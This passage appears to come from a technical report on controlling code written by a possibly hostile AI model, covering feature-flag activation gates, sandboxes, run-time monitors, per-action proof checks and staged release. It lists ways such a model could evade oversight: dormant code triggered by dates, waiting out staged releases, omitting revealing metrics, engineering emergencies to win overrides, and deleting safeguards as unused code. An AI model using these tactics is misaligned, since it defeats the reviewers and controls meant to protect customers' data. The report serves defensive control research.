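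The Act is a weaker precedent for live flags than the monitoring example suggests. The guidance is not binding, and the law often doesn't cover software that runs remotely as a service, which many feature flags control. *Recital 39* of the EU Act's preamble also ties substantial modification to making the updated version available on the market, so a company that turns on a dormant feature only for its own use would seem to have no duty under this provision. However, Orrick reports that if a manufacturer sells variants with different functions enabled, each variant counts as a distinct product.

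| Rules | Does activation without a source edit trigger review? | What can be approved in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Not for an approved option. An unapproved combination does, and a new parameter file needs its own verification. | Options tested in the "on" state, and a program's handling of every permitted parameter file |
| FDA | Yes, if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and no authorised plan covers it | Specified modifications, with the method for validating each |
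| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, if it affects compliance or the intended purpose in ways the original assessment did not cover | Later activation of a feature whose risks the original assessment covers |

All three sets of rules accept evidence gathered before activation, which supports the first step of the decision rule. None of them assumes that the developer is trying to deceive the assessor.

### How many activations to expect

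GitLab added an average of 55.52 flags a month over about five years, according to Tërnava's study. Without the 222 flags it merged in bulk in late 2020, the average would be about 52. If someone eventually turns on every flag, a project like GitLab has a rough minimum of 55 activations a month, or nearly two a day.

Percentage rollouts multiply the number of requests. If operators raise each flag in five steps, such as 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of customers, the gate receives 275 requests a month. Only the first step normally enables new code. If its certificate covers both values of the flag, in any mixture of customers, the gate can approve the later steps with a look-up. Tërnava counted how often developers added and removed flags, not how often operators flipped them, so the true number of requests could be much higher.

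Most of the cost depends on how many activations need full recertification. Suppose that half of the 55 are already within a certificate's scope, 40% get an automatic check and 10% need full recertification. Suppose also that full recertification takes two reviewers four hours each, and that one automatic check in ten fails and takes someone an hour to investigate. Then:

```
reviewer hours per month  =  55 × (0.10 × 8  +  0.40 × 0.10 × 1)  =  about 46
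```

If a reviewer can spend 120 hours a month on this work, 46 hours is a little over a third of that time. Recertifying all 55 activations in full would take 440 hours, which would require nearly four reviewers. These shares and times are assumptions, and the total is sensitive to the share of activations that need full recertification. If that share is 30% instead of 10%, the total rises to about 134 hours. Failed automatic checks account for only about two hours in either case.

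A much smaller share of configuration edits can go through full recertification. At 3,000 edits a day, a plausible figure for a company as large as Facebook, fully recertifying 1% would take 240 hours a day, the full-time work of thirty people. A company with that many edits needs wide certificates or procedures approved in advance to cover most of them.

### Review capacity when AI writes the code

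Reviewers may have little time to spare. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

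| | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests | Baseline | 3.1 times as many |
| Number of people reviewing | Baseline | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human-written review comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

Each reviewer's load doubled, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. If one recertification takes at least as much attention as a review with comments, the 11 individual reviews in the estimate above would take up all the careful reviewing that nearly four typical reviewers do in a month. Recertifying everything would take up that of about 37 reviewers.

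The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so fewer human reviews did not lead to an obvious fall in quality. This is reassuring about ordinary bugs but is almost no evidence about dormant code, because developers have no reason to reverse a feature that has never run. He and colleagues studied one company, where developers chose when to start using AI, and they note that reversals are a coarse measure that misses some defects and incidents.

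Results from open-source projects are more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI software on GitHub. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use, and that rate held steady. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, so a few very active people may account for it. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate was only about 50% before agentic tools came into use, and it then fell below 30%.

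Handing reviews to AI does not clearly solve the problem. Developers surveyed in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that AI review helped with speed and quality, but those who had adopted it did not report less difficulty keeping up, and some worried about relying on it too much.

### Letting AI write the proofs

Machine-checked proofs could spare reviewers much of this work. Finding such proofs was a serious obstacle for Necula and Lee, but AI models have become much better at it. Bursuc and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models formal specifications and asked them for code with a proof that it met them. The best results depended on the language:

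| Language | How much the tools help with the proof | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | An SMT solver does much of the work | 82% |
| Verus, for Rust programs | Also uses an SMT solver, on a more demanding language | 44% |
| Lean | The model has to supply much more of the proof | 27% |

On an older Dafny test, where the program is already written and the model only adds the hints the verifier needs, success rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. These results are from September 2025, so current models would probably do better.

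Even a moderate success rate is useful, because a failed proof attempt wastes computing time but doesn't let unsafe code through. If proofs replace half of the full recertifications in the earlier estimate, and people handle the other half as before, the monthly total falls from about 46 reviewer hours to 24.

The benchmark tasks are mostly small, self-contained programs, and each comes with a specification. To prove that no customer record leaves the network, the consumer has to specify what counts as a customer record, how the program reaches the network and what the libraries do. People still have to review that specification, as they did in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*. But one specification can cover many activations, so the work of writing and reviewing it doesn't grow with the number of flags.

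### The objection that approvals only slow delivery

Many software engineers would expect an activation gate to cause delay without preventing failures. Their best evidence comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now at Google that surveys people who build and run software. Its 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps* report found that organisations requiring approval from an outside body, such as a change board or a senior manager, were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with a lower rate of failed changes.

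Survey respondents report their own practices and results, such as how often they release software and what share of changes cause problems. DORA recruits them largely through professional networks and social media, so they are not a random sample. Each survey also covers a single point in time, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. For example, a company with fragile systems may release slowly because they are fragile and add approvals because of past failures. Still, the survey data show no sign that outside approvals prevent failures, which would be surprising if they prevented many.

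The evidence is much weaker for a dishonest producer. DORA counts a change as failed if it degrades the service and someone has to repair or reverse it. An export that quietly sends records to an outside machine would count as a success, because it doesn't degrade the service or prompt a repair. The respondents were also describing approvals of changes colleagues had made in good faith.

The finding is a good reason not to send every flag flip to a committee. It applies less well to a gate that mostly runs automatic checks, and DORA recommends replacing outside approval with peer review during development, together with automated testing.

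Certifying the "on" state at merge follows that advice. When the AI model submits a patch with a new flag, the consumer checks the code with the flag off and with it on, while people are already reviewing the patch. The certificate covers both values, so an operator who later turns on the flag only has to wait for a certificate look-up. Some of this effort goes into features that nobody ever turns on. The certificate may also lapse with the next build, so the consumer has to regenerate the automatic part of the evidence for each new build.

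That repetition is practical if machines do it. If checking each of GitLab's 403 remaining flags took 2 to 48 minutes, as Sun and colleagues' configuration tests did, one build would need roughly 13 to 320 hours of machine time, which many machines could share. But if the live system has moved outside the certified combinations by the time of the flip, the operator has to wait for a new certificate.

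### Emergencies

Waiting for a certificate is hardest to justify during an outage, when each minute may harm customers. The safest response is a kill switch that puts the program into an already certified configuration. Staff should also rehearse using the switch on every version of the program in use, since Cloudflare's failure came from applying a familiar switch to a kind of rule that the switch had never disabled before.

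Another option is to return to an earlier configuration that still has a valid certificate. This can violate the current policy, though operators tend to assume it is safe because the system once ran that way. Suppose version 7 of the exporter had a certificate last week. Version 8 lets staff mark a record as restricted, and the company tightens its policy so that restricted records must not leave the customer database. Version 7 ignores the mark, so if version 8 fails and an operator restores version 7, the exporter will send restricted records to the internal machine, even though every file and setting matches last week's certificate.

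In that example, the stored data and the policy have both changed. A return can also become unsafe in other ways:

- A newer version has reorganised the database, and the old program misreads it.
- Another service now sends requests that the old program interprets differently, as happened when Knight restored its old code while flagged orders kept arriving.
- The old configuration includes a library version in which someone has since found a serious flaw.
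- A machine name in the old settings now points to a different machine.

The gate can check for these changes after each update by comparing the old certificates' policies and assumptions with the live system. It could then keep a list of the configurations operators can still return to, so they would learn before an outage if none remain.

Sometimes neither a kill switch nor a return will help, and staff need to make an uncertified change. A limited override is better than a gate that desperate people learn to bypass. Two named people should have to approve the override, and neither should be the code producer or an agent running on the same model. The override should apply to one specified change on specified machines and expire automatically, perhaps after four hours.

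Removing an emergency change may let the old code run again, so the removal is itself an activation. Before granting the override, the gate should determine which state the system will return to, and it should check that state again when the override expires. If the old state is no longer safe, the system could move to a certified configuration with the affected feature off.

An override should not give code a new authority that could let it violate the safety policy irreversibly. Staff can undo a change that slows a website, but they can't retrieve customer records once the code has sent them to an outside machine. The European Commission's draft gives an example of a security fix that creates this kind of risk. A manufacturer finds a vulnerability in a program that encrypts files on the user's device, and releases an update that removes that function and uploads every file to a remote service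 instead. The Commission treats the update as a substantial modification, even though its purpose is to fix a vulnerability.

An untrusted producer might cause the emergency itself, for example by writing code that fails repeatedly until tired staff authorise the one change that makes it work. After an override, reviewers should therefore check why the emergency arose and who proposed the remedy, as well as whether the remedy obeyed the policy. They should also inspect any data the emergency configuration left behind, such as queued jobs. If staff need overrides every week, the consumer should find out which checks they are avoiding and either make those checks faster or certify the common emergency changes in advance.

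## Run-time limits, staged release and removal of dormant code

An activation gate acts only when someone changes the configuration. But a date, an ordinary input, or different text on a web page that the program reads can also make dormant code run for the first time, even though no flag, setting or library version has changed.

If the company treated the date as part of the configuration, the system would enter a new configuration every day, and customers' requests change far more often. A certificate therefore helps only if it covers every date and every possible input at once. A proof can do this if it treats the clock, the request and all fetched text as unknown. Testing cannot cover every date, because a tester can set the clock forward to only a few, and the producer may have chosen another. Fetched text is somewhat easier to handle, since the consumer can make the program read it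 from an internal store instead of the web. New text then enters the store as an edit, which a gate can check.

The alternative is to limit what the code can do, regardless of what activates it. For example, if the exporter has no way to connect to an outside machine, it can't send data to one, whether a flag flip, a configuration edit or a dependency bump activated it.

### What a run-time monitor can enforce

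A *run-time monitor* checks each step that a program is about to take, and stops the program if the step would break the policy. The monitor knows only what the program has done so far, which puts some policies out of its reach. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), showed that such monitors can enforce only *safety properties*, which meet three conditions:

- It is possible to judge each run of the program on its own, without knowing what the program would have done in other circumstances.
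- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing later in the run can put it right.
- Every run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. A similar rule for customer records needs a monitor with only two states:

```
state "clean":
    program reads a customer record        ->  go to "has records"
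    any other step                         ->  stay in "clean"

state "has records":
    program sends to an outside machine    ->  stop the program
    any other step                         ->  stay in "has records"
```

This monitor works the same way whether a flag, a date or a customer's request led to the attempt.

"Outsiders must learn nothing about our customers" is a different kind of policy. Suppose the program sends a partner company a number every evening that depends on how many customers are in debt. The number reveals something if it would have been different with different records. A monitor observes only the run that happened, so it cannot be used to check this. The two-state monitor would prevent the leak, but only by forbidding every outside message after a read, including harmless ones. A certificate can establish the exact policy because its proof covers all possible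 runs together, and Schneider excludes theorem provers from the result for that reason.

Monitors can't enforce every safety property either. If a policy requires the program to delete each exported file within thirty days, a monitor can detect a violation on day thirty-one. But it can't prevent the violation by stopping the program, because the deadline would still pass and the stopped program couldn't delete the file.

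Schneider's result also assumes that the monitor intercepts every relevant step and that the program cannot alter the monitor. Intercepting every relevant step can be hard because a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure. The list of what counts as "sending" can be incomplete, just as a gate's list of channels can.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this theory to gates on the actions of AI agents, many of which are irreversible. Suppose a policy requires a confirmation to follow every payment. A monitor that can hold a payment until the confirmation arrives can enforce this policy, but a gate that must allow or refuse each payment immediately cannot.

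Some rules need a judgement, such as whether an email contains personal data. If a fallible classifier makes that judgement, catching more violations eventually means blocking more harmless emails, and adding software that uses the same information cannot remove this trade-off. Ray also shows that error rates measured on ordinary traffic may not hold once someone rewrites the content to mislead the classifier. An untrusted producer may do this, so the consumer should prefer limits that depend on plain facts, such as an address.

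### Sandboxes and permissions

A *sandbox* confines a program to a fixed set of files, network addresses and system functions. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes one for code that AI agents run on Linux. The operating-system kernel enforces the rules that never depend on the program's input, and a small supervisor decides the remaining cases. In the paper's tests on one workstation, the sandbox added about 5 milliseconds to a program's startup time. Once running, the database Redis handled as many requests inside the sandbox as outside it, within measurement error.

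Sandlock can also confine the stages of a job separately. One stage could read customer records without network access and pass a summary to a second stage, which can use the network but cannot open the records. The summary still needs checking, since the first stage might include a record in it.

A sandbox rule that lets the export feature connect only to internal addresses would cover most of the earlier examples. The connection fails if someone sets `export_host` to an outside machine, if version 3 of `transfer` follows a redirect to one, or if the exporter waits until a set date to try one. As long as the sandbox works, no flag flip can break the policy by connecting to an outside address, so the company needs no new certificate to rule that out.

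Run-time limits are harder to set when the program has a good reason to do something close to what the policy forbids. Suppose the exporter must send monthly totals to an outside auditor. The sandbox then has to permit the auditor's address, but an address rule cannot distinguish totals from customer records. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safeguards for AI agents, describes a general trade-off in which stricter limits reduce the risk of a catastrophe but may block harmless actions. Asking a person to approve each irreversible action costs more and slows the agent down.

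The sandbox's rules are also configuration. Permitting the auditor's address lets the exporter do something it could not do before, so this edit should go through the activation gate.

### Checking each action

Several proposals from 2026 check each action in more detail than a sandbox can, without requiring a proof about the whole program. Most concern *tool calls*, the requests an AI agent makes to act on the outside world, such as a request to make a payment or send a file.

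Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, apply the idea of proof-carrying code to single calls. The parties write a contract, in a formal language, that states what must always be true. The agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock, and each call must come with a proof. The Airlock works out for itself what the agent has to prove:

```
for every state that fits what the agent can see and obeys the contract:
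    the model of the tool allows at least one outcome of the call, and
    every state that the model allows during the call obeys the contract
```

Suppose the contract sets a travel budget of 2,000 euros and the agent has already committed 900. A booking that might cost 1,200 could bring the total to 2,100, so the agent cannot prove that it is acceptable, and the Airlock refuses the call. The model must include at least one outcome for each call, because a call with no outcomes to check would pass automatically.

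The world may also change while the agent is working on its proof, so the proof must allow for a stated number of the Airlock's own steps between when the agent observed the state and when the call runs.

In one example, an email instructs the agent to send a passport to a fraudulent address. The Airlock blocks the request because the contract lists only the consulate as a recipient. This check works without detecting the fraud or determining why the agent made the request.

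Ciliberto and colleagues checked their theorems with the proof assistant Lean. They leave a practical evaluation to future work, including whether agents can find the proofs in time. The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the model of each tool. If the model of a booking service omits a fee that the service adds, a payment can exceed the budget even though its proof is correct.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) needs no new proof at each call. The consumer writes the policy as rules that a computer can evaluate directly, for example that the customer must have confirmed this exact refund. LeanGuard evaluates the rules before each call and refuses the call if any information is missing. Its proofs show that the evaluation matches the formal meaning of the rules. The consumer's tools check these proofs once, when they build the policy.

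The researchers tested LeanGuard with five language models on two benchmarks, one containing customer-service tasks and the other containing attacks. In the table, a direct attack gives the agent harmful instructions outright, and an indirect attack hides them in something the agent reads.

| Result | Without LeanGuard | With LeanGuard, which tells the agent why it refused a call |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-service tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
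| Calls executed against the formal rules in those tasks | At least 33 | 0 |
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary tasks completed in the attack benchmark | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The difference in customer-service tasks could be chance. In the attack benchmark, LeanGuard stopped most of the useful work because the researchers gave the agents read-only permission. Telecom was an exception because its ordinary tasks rarely need to change anything. Agents there completed about 75% of those tasks with or without LeanGuard, while the direct attack rate fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. In other fields, the low attack rates partly reflect a policy that few companies could work under.

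LeanGuard checks tool calls, so it cannot control what the agent writes in its replies. Attacks that did harm through the reply still succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel episodes, compared with 41.0% without LeanGuard. All the models came from one family, and the users were simulated. The policies for the customer-service tasks covered 43 tools in 583 lines. An AI drafted these policies and people corrected them, but the proofs would not reveal a rule that both had got wrong.

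The design that most directly addresses planted dormant code comes from Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler (2026), in *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects*. They assume that an AI model may be hostile and may hide a forbidden action behind a branch that no test reaches. In their example, the model generates a device driver, the software that operates a disk or other hardware. The driver can only propose commands. A small handwritten program, the *mediator*, holds the specification and is the only component that can send commands to the device.

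Suppose the operating system requests a write to block 100 of a disk, and the driver proposes a write to block 200. A permission check would accept the command, because block 200 is a legal address and the data comes from the right place. The mediator rejects it because it has kept the original request and compares the command with it. The same comparison would catch the exporter sending records to the wrong internal machine, which a sandbox that permits all internal addresses would miss.

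Hu and colleagues argue that a proof about code applies to one version, so each new version needs new evidence. In their design, a mediator checks the driver's actions against a specification, so the consumer can replace the driver without repeating any work. The same would hold for a flag flip. But the mediator has to receive actions in the terms the specification uses. A command such as "write these blocks" is clear by itself, whereas at the level of a file system, a single block write might be part of creating, deleting or renaming a folder. A mediator for exports needs to receive "send this customer's records to this machine", because it could do little with an encrypted stream of data. Hu and colleagues present a position paper and have not built or measured the design.

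Other proposals use "certificate" more loosely or are at an earlier stage. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) attaches receipts for approvals and run-time decisions to each action, so someone can replay the evidence later. The receipts help with accountability but don't prove that the action is safe. Gabbay has not yet measured how long his proposed cryptographic proofs take to produce.

Blocking one action can also cause trouble. In a case study by Koomullil, an agent tidying up old notes tries to delete a shared document, and the system blocks that deletion but lets the other steps continue. Blocking the deletion does no harm there, but a program whose request fails usually runs its error-handling code, which may have been dormant until then, so the limits have to apply to that code as well.

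### How the overhead compares

A code certificate takes very little time to check. In *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (2026), the median was 49 to 53 microseconds for production programs. The check covers a signature, a digest and a comparison of the functions the program imports with a permitted list. The system can store the result, so repeated runs add almost no checking time.

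Checking every action at run time adds a delay to each one. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) claims that Lean can check a simple limit, such as whether a trade is within a firm's capital, in less than a millisecond, although it takes its speed figures from other work. At one millisecond per check, checking each record separately would add about 17 minutes to an export of a million records. One check per batch of 500 records would add two seconds.

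The choice between the two approaches is therefore unlikely to depend on checking time. Certifying code requires proving or testing up front everything the code might do. Checking actions avoids that work but requires someone to write precise rules and describe what each tool does. A program that keeps proposing forbidden actions also keeps failing at its job. A consumer might reasonably certify the code to make such failures rare and still check the actions that could do irreversible harm.

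### Staged release at Cloudflare

*Staged release* applies a change to a small share of machines or users and extends it only while measurements look normal. Cloudflare already released software this way before its outages of November and December 2025, first to its own employees and then to a growing share of customers, starting with those on the free plan. Configuration changes skipped these stages and reached 90% of the company's servers within seconds. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) identifies these unstaged changes as what the two outages had in common and sets out a plan to release configuration as carefully as software.

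Cloudflare completed the plan in spring 2026. Its central component is an internal system called Snapstone. A team defines a *configuration unit*, which can be a data file or a single control flag. Snapstone packages each change to the unit and releases it gradually. Each team chooses the measurements that show whether a release to its service is working, and decides how long to wait at each stage. If the measurements get worse, Snapstone automatically restores the earlier configuration.

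When a Cloudflare program receives a configuration it cannot read, it now also keeps using the last working one where possible. The November outage, which lasted a little over two hours, began with a faulty data file for detecting automated traffic. Cloudflare expects that the same file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system stopped the release.

These reforms work well against faults that cause crashes or errors, but much less well against a safety policy violation that causes neither. For example, an export to an outside machine would leave every health metric within its usual range, so the release would continue to 100%. This is an inference from how such systems work; Cloudflare reports no such case.

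A violation that affects few customers is even harder to notice. Suppose a company has a million customers and begins with 1% of them. If the harmful code affects one customer in 100,000, there is only about a 10% chance that the first stage includes anyone affected:

```
1 - (1 - 1/100,000)^10,000  =  about 0.095
```

A code producer that knows the release plan can do better still, by making the code wait until the release is complete.

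The consumer can add measurements for its safety policy, such as the number of connections to outside addresses. It can also run the first stage on invented customer records and raise an alarm if any of them leaves the network, which would reveal some violations without exposing real customers' data. The AI model should not choose the measurements for its own code, because it could leave out one that would reveal a violation.

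An automatic reversal can itself be an activation, and it may happen within seconds, too fast to produce new evidence. So before a release starts, the gate should confirm that valid certificates cover both the new configuration and the one the system would return to. A system like Snapstone would be a convenient place for this check because it already packages each change. But teams have to bring their configuration into Snapstone, so the gate would still need to cover whatever they left out.

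### Removing dormant code

Once a company deletes dormant code, nothing can activate it. Knight Capital's Power Peg code could not have sent any orders in 2012 if the company had removed it from all its servers in 2003.

Removal usually begins with a flag whose value has settled. A tool replaces each reading of the flag with that value, deletes the branch that can no longer run, and then deletes any functions that nothing else calls:

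```
before:   if flags.on("bulk_export"):
              new_export()
          else:
              old_export()

after:    new_export()
```

Large companies, including Meta and Uber, have built tools that automate the removal of dormant code. Tërnava's figures for GitLab work out at roughly 49 removals a month.

Expiry dates can help, since developers tend to forget old flags. But a date written beside a flag, as in Kubernetes, has no effect unless something enforces it. The build could fail after the date, or the gate could block an expired flag from being turned on without fresh evidence. The running program should not enforce the date by changing the flag's value, because its behaviour would then change on that day with no edit for the gate to check, which is one of the triggers this measure ought to reduce.

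Deletion can also go wrong. The tool may conclude that nothing calls a function when another part of the program builds the function's name at run time and calls it that way. The flag may have stopped changing for most customers but not for those in one country. The "unused" branch may contain a check that other code relies on. An untrusted AI model could exploit such errors by proposing to delete a safeguard as unused code.

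Deleting dormant code also requires a new build, so the old certificates lapse unless the consumer shows that the program still behaves the same in every configuration in use.

Deleting `old_export` also removes a fallback. While the old code remains in the program, an operator can return to it in seconds by turning the flag off. After deletion, the operator has to deploy an older build, which takes longer and may bring back other old faults. It therefore makes sense to keep a fallback for a trial period, with a certificate for the configuration that uses it, and then delete it. Kill switches that guard against serious harm should stay as long as the feature does.

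Developers can remove dormant code only if they recognise it as dormant. Server records may show that a function has not run for six months, but it could be a year-end report, an error handler or malicious code waiting for a trigger. A tool that looks for settled flags will not find a function that waits for a date inside otherwise active code.

### Substitutes and complements

| Measure | What it can stop | When it acts | What the consumer must trust |
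|---|---|---|---|
| Recertification at activation | Violations by code that a configuration change enables | Before the change takes effect | The evidence, and the list of ways to change the configuration |
| Sandbox or permissions | Any action outside fixed limits, whatever triggered it | When the program attempts the action | The operating system, and the choice of limits |
| Rule or proof for each action | Actions that break a detailed rule | Before each action | The checker, the models or records of outside systems, and the interception of every action |
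| Staged release | Faults that show up in the chosen measurements | After the change has reached some machines or users | The measurements |
| Removal of dormant code | Any later use of the deleted code | Before anyone tries to activate it | The analysis that found the code unused |

A run-time limit can replace recertification when it covers the whole policy. If the rule is that the exporter must never connect to an outside machine, a sandbox enforces it for every flag, setting, library version and date, so recertifying each flip to check that rule would add little. Deleting dormant code also removes the need to recertify it.

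Recertification is still useful where a run-time limit would be too coarse, as with the auditor's monthly totals, and where the policy concerns what outsiders can infer from the program's behaviour. It can also find a violation before customers depend on the feature, whereas a monitor stops the program while it is running.

Staged release complements certification in every case. It detects ordinary faults, such as a slow or unreliable export, that a certificate about customer records would not cover. But like Facebook's live trials, it cannot replace a certificate when a policy forbids even one leak.

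A company could therefore delete the dormant code it doesn't need, put firm limits on the rest, and recertify an activation only where those limits are not enough. The gate would then have fewer flag flips to check, but edits to the limits would need its strictest review, since one careless edit could expose every feature that relies on them.
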